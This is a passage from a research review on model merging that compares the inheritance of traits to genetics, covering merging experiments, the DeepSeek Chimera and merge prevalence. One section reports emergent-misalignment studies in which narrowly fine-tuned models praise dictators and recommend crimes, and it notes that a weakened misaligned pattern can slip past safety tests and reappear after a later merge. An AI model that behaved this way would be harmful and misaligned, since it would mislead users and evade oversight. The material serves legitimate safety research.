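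Merging these specialists by task arithmetic partly made up for this. Some merges amplified the improvements, but those that included the specialist in rephrasing diluted them, possibly because the measures conflict. A faithful model should lose confidence in its answer when someone shortens its reasoning, adds a mistake to it or replaces it with filler, but it should keep its answer when someone only rephrases the reasoning. Three specialists therefore learned to react to changes in the text while the fourth learned to ignore one kind of change, so their weight changes may partly have cancelled out.

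Sun and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test blending, and task arithmetic can strengthen a trait by adding several weight changes in the same direction. Still, faithfulness doesn't seem to fit just one of the listed outcomes, because merging can amplify it or cancel part of it, depending on which version of the trait each parent learned.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Some models become unsafe as a side effect of fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters for merging because a developer could combine several specialists that had each become broadly misaligned by learning from different flawed data.

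Two 2026 studies suggest that such models go wrong in similar ways. Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how much the head pushed the model's internal activity towards misaligned answers. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

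Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the base model's output. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. In another test, putting one copy's output from the three shared heads into another copy reproduced between 59% and 119% of those heads' original effect. They used only nine prompts in the final tests and did not merge any models.

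Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied three published adapters for a larger Qwen model, trained on the same three kinds of bad advice. All three shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Nadaf also found this pattern in the model before any fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task.

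The following prediction is an inference from these results. If the same change in the same components makes several specialists misaligned, that change belongs to the shared part of their task vectors, which averaging preserves in full. A shortcut learned by every parent survives averaging for the same reason. Averaging these specialists should therefore produce a model about as misaligned as its parents, even though no two of them learned from the same data. Adding their task vectors should produce a model more misaligned than its parents.

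One reason for doubt is that models can share a pattern of internal activity without sharing the weight changes that produce it, and merging acts on weights. When Nadaf removed the pattern from the weight updates during training instead of from the activity, misalignment hardly changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. However, he also found that the weight changes of the three published adapters were heavily concentrated in a small set of shared directions. The specialists therefore probably share some of the relevant weight changes, but it is unclear how many.

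The second doubt comes from an actual merge. Nadaf trained four adapters, each on a different kind of bad data, and added their task vectors. He measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probability the result gave to a fixed set of misaligned answers. If the effects had added up, the merge would have scored far above every parent, but it scored below three of the four. The merge scored 115.6, while a single model trained on all four kinds of data scored 128.2. Nadaf attributes the merge's low score to the changes crowding into the same weights and interfering with one another.

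This result is evidence against the effects simply adding up, but it can't show whether the merged model was misaligned, because the measure evidently rises with almost any fine-tuning. A model trained on four kinds of harmless data scored 115.2, almost as much as the merge. Yet a language model judged only 1.0% of that model's answers misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the model trained on four kinds of bad data. Averaging the adapters and judging the merged model's answers would be a more direct test.

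If only one parent is misaligned, averaging should weaken the misalignment considerably. When Nadaf injected the shared pattern into the original model at five increasing strengths, 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the answers were misaligned. As with the suppressed greeting habit, a merged model could carry a version of the pattern too weak for a safety test to detect, and a later merge with a similar model could bring the misalignment back.

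## Experiments on repeated merging and on parents that do not combine

Most of the experiments so far merged their parents once. Fisher's variance calculation for blending inheritance concerns repeated merging, in which merged models become parents and each further average removes more of the family's variety. Gilestro followed small language models through six generations of merging and also investigated why some parents cannot be merged.

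His results come from a single-author preprint of September 2026. He ran most experiments with only three to five random seeds, on language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the code and the first draft under his direction. The results are therefore provisional, although he reports several that went against his expectations.

### Learning from a single parent

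Some experiments test, without any merging, how closely real networks follow the simulation of random loss. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, trained a fresh copy only on the digits the first one drew, and repeated this for fifteen generations. The original data contained thirty kinds of digit, ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses. By the end, a separate classifier found only one kind among the generated digits. When he mixed in about 10% real digits in each generation, all thirty kinds survived.

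The simulation needed only about 5% real data, because the image generator produced its most common drawings too often and so lost rare ones faster than it would by chance. Two networks that generated sequences had the opposite bias. They gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the simulation but also produced spurious items. Real networks therefore match the simulation only after a correction, whose direction depends on the kind of network.

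### Three specialists, averaged or kept apart

For the merging experiments, Gilestro trained three LoRA adapters on the same frozen base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. A program marked the answers to all three kinds of task right or wrong. He compared the best single adapter with a plain average of the adapters, a TIES merge, and routing.

On easy tasks, merging beat the best specialist. With a base model of 0.5 billion weights, the merged models answered 65% of the questions correctly and the best specialist 59%, averaged over five seeds. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 87% and 81%, averaged over three seeds. With an unrelated base model of 1.7 billion weights, they were 66% and 61%. Much of the benefit came from handling a wider range of tasks. The merged 1.7-billion-weight model scored 32% on its worst family of tasks, while the best specialist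 by that measure scored 13%.

The midparent value can't be higher than the best parent's score, so these merges also did better than blending predicts. The evidence is weaker for plain averaging than for TIES. On the smallest model, only the TIES merge had a statistically significant lead over the best specialist, though the plain average was ahead in four of five seeds.

On hard tasks, the plain average of the adapters for the 7-billion-weight model scored 41%, the same as the best specialist, and routing scored 50%. Routing was ahead in every seed. On the 1.7-billion-weight model, routing scored 33% and the average scored 17%, which was below the best specialist.

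Gilestro explains the gap by what he calls headroom, the difference between the average's score and the score the specialists would reach if each question went to the right one. On the easy tasks, the 7-billion-weight average got everything right on two of the three families, so routing could do little to improve it. The base model could nearly do those tasks by itself, and diluting the specialists' changes did no harm. This agrees with Rahamim and colleagues' earlier finding that corrections survive merging best when the base model is already close to the right answer. No one has tested whether the benefit of routing grows in proportion to the headroom.

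Gilestro made many merges with randomly chosen shares of the parents and kept the one that did best on held-out questions. On hard tasks, the chosen merge did better in every seed than a merge whose shares were fixed in advance, including one seed where the fixed merge failed badly.

### Six generations

The longest experiment started three lineages from one base model with 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill from a public dataset, such as science questions or reading comprehension. Each child continued training its parent's adapter on 300 examples of the new skill, plus 150 examples of its lineage's earlier skills to prevent forgetting. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so they had been trained on different skills at first but on the same six by the end.

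The rule under test determined whether a lineage merged with a partner after each round of training. Each merge averaged two adapters with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 or of 0.3 and 0.7, whichever worked better on held-out questions. The table shows final accuracy across all six skills, over three seeds.

| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 79.6% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 79.2% |
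| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 79.3% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 66% |
| Always merge with another lineage | 27% |
| Always merge with another lineage, with old skills rehearsed on the model's own examples | 31% |
| No lineages: one model learns all six skills | 80% |

Lineages that always merged with each other scored about as well as the others for three generations, and then their score fell from 65% to 27%. On skills they had already learned, they ended at 24%, while the lineages that never merged or merged only when it helped stayed near 78%. Blending can't explain this drop, because an average of lineages that each score about 65% should also score about 65%, and the next round of training should raise it.

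Merging with an ancestor did much better than merging with a contemporary in every seed. Gilestro's explanation is that an ancestor lacks only what its descendant has learned since, and has learned nothing differently. But lineages merged with an ancestor still finished more than 13 points below those that never merged. Dilution probably accounts for some of this gap, since the ancestor lacks the lineage's three newest skills and averaging weakens them.

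The lineages that could refuse a merge learned faster at first, leading the non-merging lineages 68% to 60%, but they lost that lead by the end. They refused 44% of proposed merges in the first generation and all of them in the sixth. Gilestro had expected refusals to rise as partners had less to offer. He tested this with a second timetable, in which all lineages started with the same skill, differed most in the third generation and ended alike. Refusals still rose from 44% to 89%. Once he controlled for the generation, refusals had no detectable relation to what a partner could offer.

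He also suspected a clash between two of the datasets. Both contain questions with two options, but the answers are "yes" or "no" in one and "1" or "2" in the other. In two further timetables, all lineages learned this pair either in the first two generations or in the last two. The lineages that had to merge collapsed under both timetables, to 28% and 39%, while those that never merged reached 80% and 78%. Under the late timetable, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before the lineages had learned the clashing pair, so the clash didn't determine when it happened.

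The remaining possible causes are the amount of training each adapter had received and the number of skills it held. Gilestro could not separate them because they rose together in all four timetables.

Finally, he added selection by restarting the worst lineage from the best one after every generation. This raised scores early on but barely changed the final scores. All the lineages would eventually learn every skill, so merging and selection could only help them reach one adapter's capacity sooner.

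### Opposite conventions

Conflicting answers didn't determine when that collapse happened, but they can ruin a single merge. Gilestro showed this first with small image classifiers. Two networks trained from different random starting weights on the same labels had an error barrier of 4 percentage points between them. Renumbering and rescaling their units to match reduced the barrier to 0.1 points. Two networks trained with conflicting labels for some classes had a barrier of 50 points, and matching their units in the same way left it almost unchanged. As he increased the proportion of conflicting classes, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%.

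He then tested differences that did not conflict by training the two networks in each pair on separate classes, for up to 6.4 times as long as the base model's training. Each network forgot the other's classes and scored about 50% alone, but their average scored 95.5% regardless of how long they had trained. Few merges in the literature outperform both parents by so much.

Two language-model specialists gave a similar result. They had learned opposite conventions for sorting a list when the question didn't give the direction. At full conflict, each parent scored between 23% and 25% on these questions. The merged models scored 2%, 12% and 16% in the three seeds, below the figure of about 24% expected from blending. Gilestro points out that one model can't answer the same question in two ways, so it must disagree with at least one parent. That alone doesn't explain why the merged models scored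 below both parents. Possibly they did so because a language model writes an answer piece by piece, and a list that switches order partway through is wrong under either convention.

The majority-vote calculation predicts a tie between the parents in such cases. Here the merged model did worse than choosing one parent at random, because there is no useful halfway point between ascending and descending order.

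### How long the parents trained

Gilestro also trained language-model specialists with no conflict for 1 to 12 passes over their data. With longer training, the merged model's accuracy on the parents' private tasks rose from 76% to 95%, and it rose in every seed. Several other studies found that longer training harms merging.

Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on mathematics and another on programming. They mixed the copies' outputs layer by layer, rather than averaging their weights, and tested the mixture on problems that needed both skills. Both specialists kept improving with more training, but the mixture first improved and then got worse as the specialists' internal representations drifted apart. Adding ordinary text to the specialists' training didn't help. A small trained router that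 set each specialist's share separately for each piece of text did better than any fixed share.

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, varied the training time more systematically, from 2 to 2,048 steps. They merged eight CLIP models fine-tuned on different image tasks, and seven T5 models fine-tuned on text tasks. The individual models kept improving with more training, but most merges of fully fine-tuned CLIP and T5 models performed best when the models had been trained for between 256 and 512 steps. With longer training, merges made with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE lost about 3 points on images and about 4 on text.

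Plain averaging was the exception for fully fine-tuned parents. On the image tasks, it reached its best accuracy, 65.9%, at the full 2,048 training steps, though the other recipes still scored higher. With LoRA adapters, its accuracy also fell with more training, from 65.4% at 128 steps to 60.3% at 2,048.

Horoi and colleagues traced the damage to memorised examples. They trained 40 models on each image task, leaving out different examples each time, and measured how much a model's confidence in an example depended on having seen it. This effect was never above 0.01 for the easiest examples, but for the hardest it rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048, which suggests that much of the late training went into memorising individual unusual examples. More than half of the examples that a specialist got right and the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. Only one parent has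 memorised such an example, and Zaman and colleagues had already found that averaging tends to lose traits that only one parent has. But leaving out the hardest examples made the merges worse, so learning some of them is useful.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, obtained partly opposite results. They trained LoRA specialists in mathematics, programming, instruction following, languages and safety from three Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion weights. They measured training time relative to the point where each specialist did best on held-out data. With five times that much training, plain averages of the specialists lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy. TIES merges improved by 2.5 to 8.7 points with 1.5 to 5 times that much training.

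The same pattern appeared in the merged models' safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that merges of the largest model refused.

| Training time of the specialists | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the normal time | 24.0% | 51.5% |
| Normal | 25.5% | 53.5% |
| Twice | 14.0% | 64.0% |
| Three times | 17.0% | 68.5% |
| Five times | 6.0% | 64.0% |

Only one of the five parents had learned to refuse, so averaging reduced that change to a fifth of its size. If the other specialists' changes also grew as they trained longer, they may have outweighed it. The loss barrier between pairs of parents grew steadily with training but stayed moderate, so Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that the parents were still in the same basin and that the problem was noise specific to each parent.

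Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about TIES may arise because their adapters were larger, with a size of 16 compared with 8 in the other study. The two studies agree that too much training is harmful when adapters are merged by plain averaging. Gilestro's contrary result comes from merging pairs of parents trained on generated puzzles. Such puzzles contain few oddities to memorise, and a parent keeps half of its change in a merge of two but only an eighth in a merge of eight. These differences may explain the contrary result, but nobody has tested them together.

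His own six-generation experiment also leaves the question open. He couldn't rule out two possible causes of the collapse, and one was how long the adapters were trained. If that was the main cause, the result would agree with the other studies and conflict with his claim that only conflicting conventions break merging.

### Predicting a bad merge

Developers would like to know whether two parents are compatible before merging them. Gilestro built 39 pairs of LoRA specialists from 13 training conditions and three seeds. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had trained for longer on separate tasks, and some had trained on the same questions without a conflict. He measured the damage from merging as the accuracy lost compared with using the parent trained for each task.

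The best predictor of the damage from merging was how often the two parents gave different answers to the same questions. Its rank correlation with the damage was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.40 when the results for each training condition were predicted from the others. Neither the distance nor the angle between the parents' weight changes had a detectable relation to the damage. Cao and colleagues similarly found that differences in internal activity predicted losses much better than conflicts between weights did.

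A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and with only 39 pairs, the differences between the six predictors Gilestro tested were not statistically significant. He had expected that counting only the questions on which both parents were confident would predict better, since a parent that is unsure of an answer shouldn't do much harm, but it worked no better.

In the first version of his test, a different predictor looked best: the angle between the parents' weight changes, with a correlation of 0.60. That version left out pairs that trained on the same questions and agreed. When he added them, the correlation dropped to 0.03. Parents trained on the same questions have similar weight changes and also merge worse, so the angle had mostly reflected shared training data. Other studies that didn't vary shared data separately may have made the same mistake.

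### Families that grow alike

Merging repeatedly within a family of models brings smaller and smaller gains, even when the parents are compatible. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* using model kinship, the similarity of two models' weight changes relative to their common base model. Kinship is close to 0 for unrelated changes and 1 for changes in the same direction. The paper defines a merge's gain as its score minus the mean of its parents' scores (the midparent value).

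They applied both measures to merges that hobbyists had made from Mistral-7B and uploaded to a public repository. More than four in five of the merges they list scored within a point of the midparent value. This is weak evidence of blending because many of the parents had similar scores, so their merges were very likely to score near the midparent value anyway.

A line of fourteen successive merges produced one of the best models of its size on a public leaderboard. The first eight merges gained an average of 0.37 points each, with kinship between the parents ranging from 0.59 to 0.93. The last six gained an average of 0.06 points each, with kinship of at least 0.93. Hu and colleagues compare this plateau to inbreeding. Across a sample of merges, lower kinship went with larger gains or losses, so merging distant relatives was also riskier.

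They then ran a controlled version with three fine-tuned Mistral models whose average scores on three tests were 61.8, 63.7 and 66.3. In each generation they merged the best three models in pairs using SLERP, which is close to plain averaging for models that share a base. The last column of the table gives the kinship that exact averaging would produce if three unrelated, equally strong parents were repeatedly merged in pairs.

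| Generation | Scores of the merged models | Kinship of their parents | Kinship under exact averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2, 64.0, 66.8 | −0.02 to 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 61.3, 61.5, 68.7 | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 67.7, 68.6 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 68.0, 68.5, 68.5 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.95 |

The calculated values follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the three task vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ are at right angles and have length 1. After one round, any two merged models share one parent, and the cosine of the angle between them is

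$$\frac{\tfrac{a+b}{2}\cdot\tfrac{a+c}{2}}{\left\lVert\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right\rVert\,\left\lVert\tfrac{a+c}{2}\right\rVert}=\frac{1/4}{1/2}=\frac12.$$

Another round gives 5/6, and the next 21/22. The variance in weights shrinks to a quarter in each round, whereas Fisher calculated that it would shrink to a half for random mates in a large population. In a family of three, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so any two of them have a correlation of $-\tfrac12$, and his formula gives $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac12)=\tfrac14$.

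The real family's weights became alike slightly faster than the blending arithmetic predicts for a family that gets no new fine-tuning, because Hu and colleagues always chose the best models and could merge a parent with its own offspring. The overall loss of variety still roughly matched the prediction.

The spread of scores also narrowed, from 7.4 points in the second generation to 0.5 in the fourth, partly because of selection. But the scores didn't converge on the average of the original parents. A second experiment with Llama 2 shows this most clearly, because each parent specialized in a different test. The last column of the table gives the range across three nearly identical models after six generations, when the kinship between their parents was 0.99.

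| Test | Three original parents | Midparent | Final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.4, 9.5, 38.0 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 39.0, 42.0, 56.7 | 45.9 | 44.3–44.5 |
| Common sense (Winogrande) | 68.9, 73.4, 77.9 | 73.4 | 78.3–78.5 |

The family became uniform, as it would under blending. But it kept most of the best parent's mathematical ability, scored slightly below the parents' average on falsehoods, and slightly exceeded every parent on common sense. Selection for a high average score raised the mathematics and common-sense results. Shrinking variety in a family therefore does not show that its members' skills have settled at the parents' average.

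To escape the plateau, Hu and colleagues added one extra merge per generation, between the best model and the candidate least related to it. The best Mistral merge then reached 69.13 instead of 68.72, and the best Llama merge 53.4 instead of 53.2. These gains are too small to be more than weak evidence that the extra merge helps. By the fifth generation, the kinship between the Mistral parents was again at least 0.59. Merging with a distant relative only reuses variation that the family already had, so in Fisher's terms the supply of new variation was still zero.

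### Competition for questions

Another way to slow the loss of variety is to change which models survive. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, an evolutionary method that keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them. Each merge splits the weights at a random point and uses SLERP on both sides, swapping the parents' shares after the split. The new model enters the archive if it is fitter than the worst model in it.

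Fitness depends on how many other models can answer the same questions. If $s_{ij}$ is 1 when model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, its fitness is

$$f_i=\sum_j \frac{s_{ij}}{z_j},$$

where $z_j$ is the number of models in the archive that answer question $j$ correctly. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A question that only one model can answer is worth a full point to it. If ten can answer it, each gets a tenth, so a mediocre model with a rare skill can survive. M2N2 also chooses partners by how well one answers the questions that the other gets wrong, with extra credit for questions that few models can answer.

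Abrantes and colleagues measured variety by how evenly the models in the archive split between success and failure on each question. The measure is 0 if all the models succeed or all fail, and 1 if half succeed. Under an ordinary genetic algorithm, which keeps the models with the highest total scores, variety fell to nearly zero as the archive filled with copies of one solution. Merging sped up that loss. Under M2N2, variety rose sharply at first and then declined gradually as weak models dropped out. Most of the training questions could still be answered by at least one model in the archive.

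Competition therefore slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. When the researchers weakened the competition, the archive converged earlier and on worse solutions. When they started from random networks, they also made random changes to the weights, which add variation as fine-tuning would. They didn't do this for large language models, where random changes don't work well, so all the variety came from the original parents.

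The language-model experiment merged a model specialized in mathematics with a model trained to act in simulated environments. Both were derived from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The table shows the scores of the parents and the merged models on a mathematics test and a web-shopping test, with the merged models' scores averaged over three runs.

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
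| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Agent specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 |
| Midparent value | 40.3 | 44.4 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 |
| SLERP with one searched share per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 |

The M2N2 model lost almost half of the specialist's mathematics score, although Sakana AI's own summary, *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, describes it as excelling at both tasks. Its mathematics score is almost exactly the midparent value, while its shopping score is close to the better parent's. The merge with one share per layer stayed within 7 points of the midparent value on both tests. None of these merges is a plain average with equal shares, so they are weak evidence about blending, but they show again that the same merge can affect two skills very differently.

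Traits that nobody selected for can also survive merging. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators, one trained on Japanese prompts and three mainly on English ones, and scored the results only on Japanese prompts. The final model still understood English. It drew more similar pictures for a Japanese caption and its English translation than any parent did, with a similarity of 0.79 against 0.70 for the best parent.

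*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reports that variety can survive in a population of merged models. Its eight models had different strengths, and one correctly answered chemistry questions that none of the others could. On a few questions, at least one merged model was right when every baseline, including a model with 72 billion weights, was wrong. Because these questions were chosen as examples, they don't show how common such cases are.

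Abrantes and colleagues suspect that models that evolve together will stay compatible, because a model that drifts too far produces no useful offspring and dies out. They haven't tested this. Gilestro's lineages collapsed even though they merged with each other in every generation, but that rule also meant that none of them could die out, so there was no selection pressure to stay compatible.

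## Merged models in use: laboratories, the DeepSeek Chimera and public repositories

Companies that develop large language models mostly average models from their own training runs, while hobbyists and smaller firms merge models that other people have released. Few merged models are tested to see which traits they inherited, but the merges of DeepSeek's R1 and V3-0324 were.

### Averages within one laboratory

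According to its report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta averaged late checkpoints of the main training run to produce the Llama 3 base model, and during fine-tuning it averaged models trained with different data and settings. For Gemma 2, released the same year, Google ran its fine-tuning several times with different settings and averaged the resulting models. Each company had trained all the models it averaged.

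Several newer reports describe averages of checkpoints from a single run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the released base model is an average of the last six checkpoints, saved about 1.6 billion tokens (words and word fragments) apart. Newer checkpoints had larger shares, and the developers found the average consistently better than any of the six. For *LLaDA2.0* (2025), a family of models that generate text in blocks, the developers instead averaged the checkpoints with the best validation scores.

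Nvidia's developers used averaging mainly to measure the model's quality during training, as they describe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). A checkpoint from the middle of training is noisy because the learning rate is still high, so developers usually judge the model by running a separate continuation in which the learning rate falls. Nvidia averaged recent checkpoints instead, which avoided continuations that would have taken about 16% of the computing budget for the whole run. During the last 5 trillion of the 25 trillion training tokens, the learning rate of the main run fell too, and the averages lost their advantage. By the end they were no better than the trained model.

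*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a similar result. The model's developers tried several averages drawn from 16 late checkpoints, and others from 13 checkpoints of a further continuation. None was consistently better than the best single checkpoint, so they kept that one. Averaging and a falling learning rate both reduce training noise, so a run that has already used one has less to gain from the other.

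These averages say almost nothing about blending, because checkpoints saved so close together have nearly the same skills and habits.

Other laboratories merge parents that differ more. To make Command A (2025), the Canadian company Cohere fine-tuned several specialists from one of its own models and merged them, then trained new specialists from the result and merged those too. Scharff and colleagues describe merging a fine-tuned model back into its base as the standard way to reduce forgetting. They mention BgGPT, a Bulgarian-language model whose developers repeatedly merged specialists with their base model, Google's Gemma 2, so one parent came from another company.

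Much less is known about closed models. Their weights, code and training data are hidden from users (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*), so outsiders can't tell whether a closed model is an average, what its parents were or what shares they had unless the developer publishes this.

### The DeepSeek Chimera

Klagges and colleagues at TNG Technology Consulting, a German company, made the largest merge with a detailed public record. They combined R1 and V3-0324, two models with 671 billion weights each, neither of which TNG had trained. The company hoped to combine R1's reasoning with V3-0324's shorter answers, which take less computing time to generate.

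DeepSeek-V3 and its descendants are mixture-of-experts models. Shared experts and attention blocks process every token. Most layers also contain 256 "routed experts", which are blocks of weights, and a small trained component picks 8 of them for each token, so only about 37 billion weights are active for any one token. The experts are parts of a single model, unlike the separately fine-tuned specialists in earlier merges.

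This design allowed Klagges and colleagues to make two series of merges. In the first, they averaged all the weights, varying R1's share from 0 to 1. In the second, they averaged only the routed experts and copied everything else from V3-0324. They measured general ability as the mean score on AIME-2024, a mathematics competition, and MT-Bench, which covers a range of written tasks, and they also counted the output tokens.

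Output length followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then climbing steeply around equal shares. It rose less smoothly than general ability but less abruptly than the closing marker, which switched on near a share of 0.504. The majority-vote calculation showed that averaging logits can produce both the curve and the switch.

When the parents have equal shares, such a curve passes close to the average of their values, so the whole series is needed to see that length doesn't rise in proportion to R1's share.

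In the second series, which merged only the routed experts, the marker appeared about as often as in the first series, but the answers were much shorter. This suggests that the routed experts largely determine whether the model closes its reasoning with the marker, while the length of R1's answers also depends on other parts of the network.

A third set of merges supports the same conclusion. Klagges and colleagues merged the parents in equal shares, but only the tables of weights that differed between them by more than a threshold, and copied the rest from V3-0324. As they raised the threshold, most shared experts dropped out of the merge first, then the attention blocks. Answers became steadily shorter while general ability stayed about the same. General ability began to fall only when the threshold was so high that routed experts were dropping out too.

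The released model, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, takes all its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, without further training. It scored about as well as R1 and used about 40% fewer output tokens than R1. By late May 2025, the hosting service Chutes was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day with it.

No weight in the Chimera is an average of its parents' weights, so it is not evidence for or against blending. Among the merges in actual use, it comes closest to particulate inheritance, because parts copied whole from one parent brought nearly all of that parent's reasoning ability but only part of its wordiness. The evidence is limited because the two tests that guided the search also supported the main claim about the finished model, and the only other test was BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. None of the three measures refusals or other safety behaviour, so it is unclear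 which parent the Chimera resembles in those respects.

Klagges and colleagues think that the two parents lie in the same valley of the loss landscape, because none of the merges broke. Their result agrees with the theory that models with a long shared training history can be averaged, and extends it to models far larger than those in the experiments on loss barriers.

### Shorter reasoning in smaller models

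Huawei researchers tried to shorten reasoning by merging before TNG did. In *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) merged DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that writes shorter answers. Task arithmetic and TIES cut answer length by about half without reducing accuracy. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning models, gives the study's largest reduction as 55%.

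The method worked less well at other sizes. According to another survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that merged models with 1.5 billion weights struggled to acquire long reasoning. With 14 and 32 billion weights, it was hard to shorten the answers much without making the reasoning worse.

The Chimera has about twenty times as many weights as the largest of these models, so size alone can't be the obstacle. Klagges and colleagues credit the mixture-of-experts design, which let them treat the routed experts separately. That is plausible, because an ordinary network uses every weight for every token and has no routed experts to copy. But the parents and the recipes also differed, and nobody has applied both recipes to the same pair of models.

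Further training is an alternative to merging, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared the two in its 2025 report on Kimi k1.5. It averaged a model trained for long reasoning with one trained for short reasoning. The merged model used tokens far more efficiently than the long-reasoning parent, with only a small loss of performance. Klagges and colleagues note that the company got even more efficient models by training with a penalty for long answers, but merging took less computation.

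Recent work on this problem gives each layer its own share. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) states the general form. If $\theta_0$ is the base model, $\theta_r$ the reasoning model and $\lambda_l$ the share for layer $l$, the weights of that layer in the merged model are

$$\theta_{\text{merged},l}=\theta_{0,l}+\lambda_l\,(\theta_{r,l}-\theta_{0,l})=(1-\lambda_l)\,\theta_{0,l}+\lambda_l\,\theta_{r,l}.$$

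A share of 0 or 1 copies a layer whole, and any share in between blends it, so one formula covers both kinds of merge.

In *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, Xia (2026) sets how much each parent contributes to each layer by estimating how much that layer's weights affect the model's predictions. The estimate needs only random tokens as input. Combined with TIES, the method scored 90.2 on a mathematics test with a pair of 7-billion-weight models, compared with 84.0 for an earlier method that also set contributions by layer. With a pair of 1.5-billion-weight models, it averaged 47.3 on the tests, compared with 43.3 for the earlier method, and its answers were 92.6% shorter than the reasoning parent's.

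Xia argues that task arithmetic and its variants assume a model's output changes linearly with the merging coefficient, and that merges of long- and short-reasoning models systematically violate this assumption. *Revisiting Model Interpolation For Efficient Reasoning* reports a compatible result for plain weighted averages of an instruction-following model and a reasoning model. As the reasoning model's share grew, the merged model's behaviour passed through three distinct stages. A well-chosen average also beat more sophisticated merging methods in both quality and length. The switch in TNG's merges was therefore probably not peculiar to DeepSeek's models. How a model reasons seems to be one of the traits that blend least well, even when overall test scores change smoothly.

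### How common merges are

Hugging Face lets uploaders record a model's parents. Laufer and colleagues used these records to map the family relations among 1.86 million models. Most families spread widely from one popular base model, but some lines of descent run for nearly 40 generations. Merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of descent, such as fine-tuning.

Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar related models were, treating the properties listed on each model's page, such as its language, licence and task, as its DNA. Fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent, which suggests that fine-tuning changes models quickly and in similar directions. They left merged models out of this analysis because having several parents turns the family tree into a more complicated network. They call merging a form of sexual reproduction and leave its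 genetics as an open question.

They also suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site could eventually belong to one connected family. This may take a long time, because averaging works best between models with a common base, so most merges probably combine models already in the same family.

Minut and colleagues give a much higher figure for a different group of models. They write in their introduction that about 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, were merged models in 2025, but they don't explain the count. Both findings can be true because the repository holds every model that anyone uploads, while the leaderboard holds models that somebody wanted to rank. Merging can raise a score slightly with little computation, and Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached top positions on the leaderboard.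 Neither finding shows how much people use merged models.

The repository has kept growing. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) put its size at 2.9 million models in July 2026, but they don't estimate how many are merges.

Public merges are poor evidence of what merging does to a trait, even when they are correctly labelled. A hobbyist can make dozens of merges and upload only the best, so published merges look better than typical ones. Hitit and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 15 random groups of public fine-tuned models for each merge size and reporting the average result.

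Public merges also lack controls. A hobbyist usually publishes one merge with one set of shares, and the parents typically differ in several ways. If the merged model is curt, that could come from either parent, from both, or from the merging itself. Many popular merges have parents that are themselves merges, and repeated merging makes the models in a family more alike, so two successful merges from the same family are hardly independent evidence.

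### Identifying the parents from the weights

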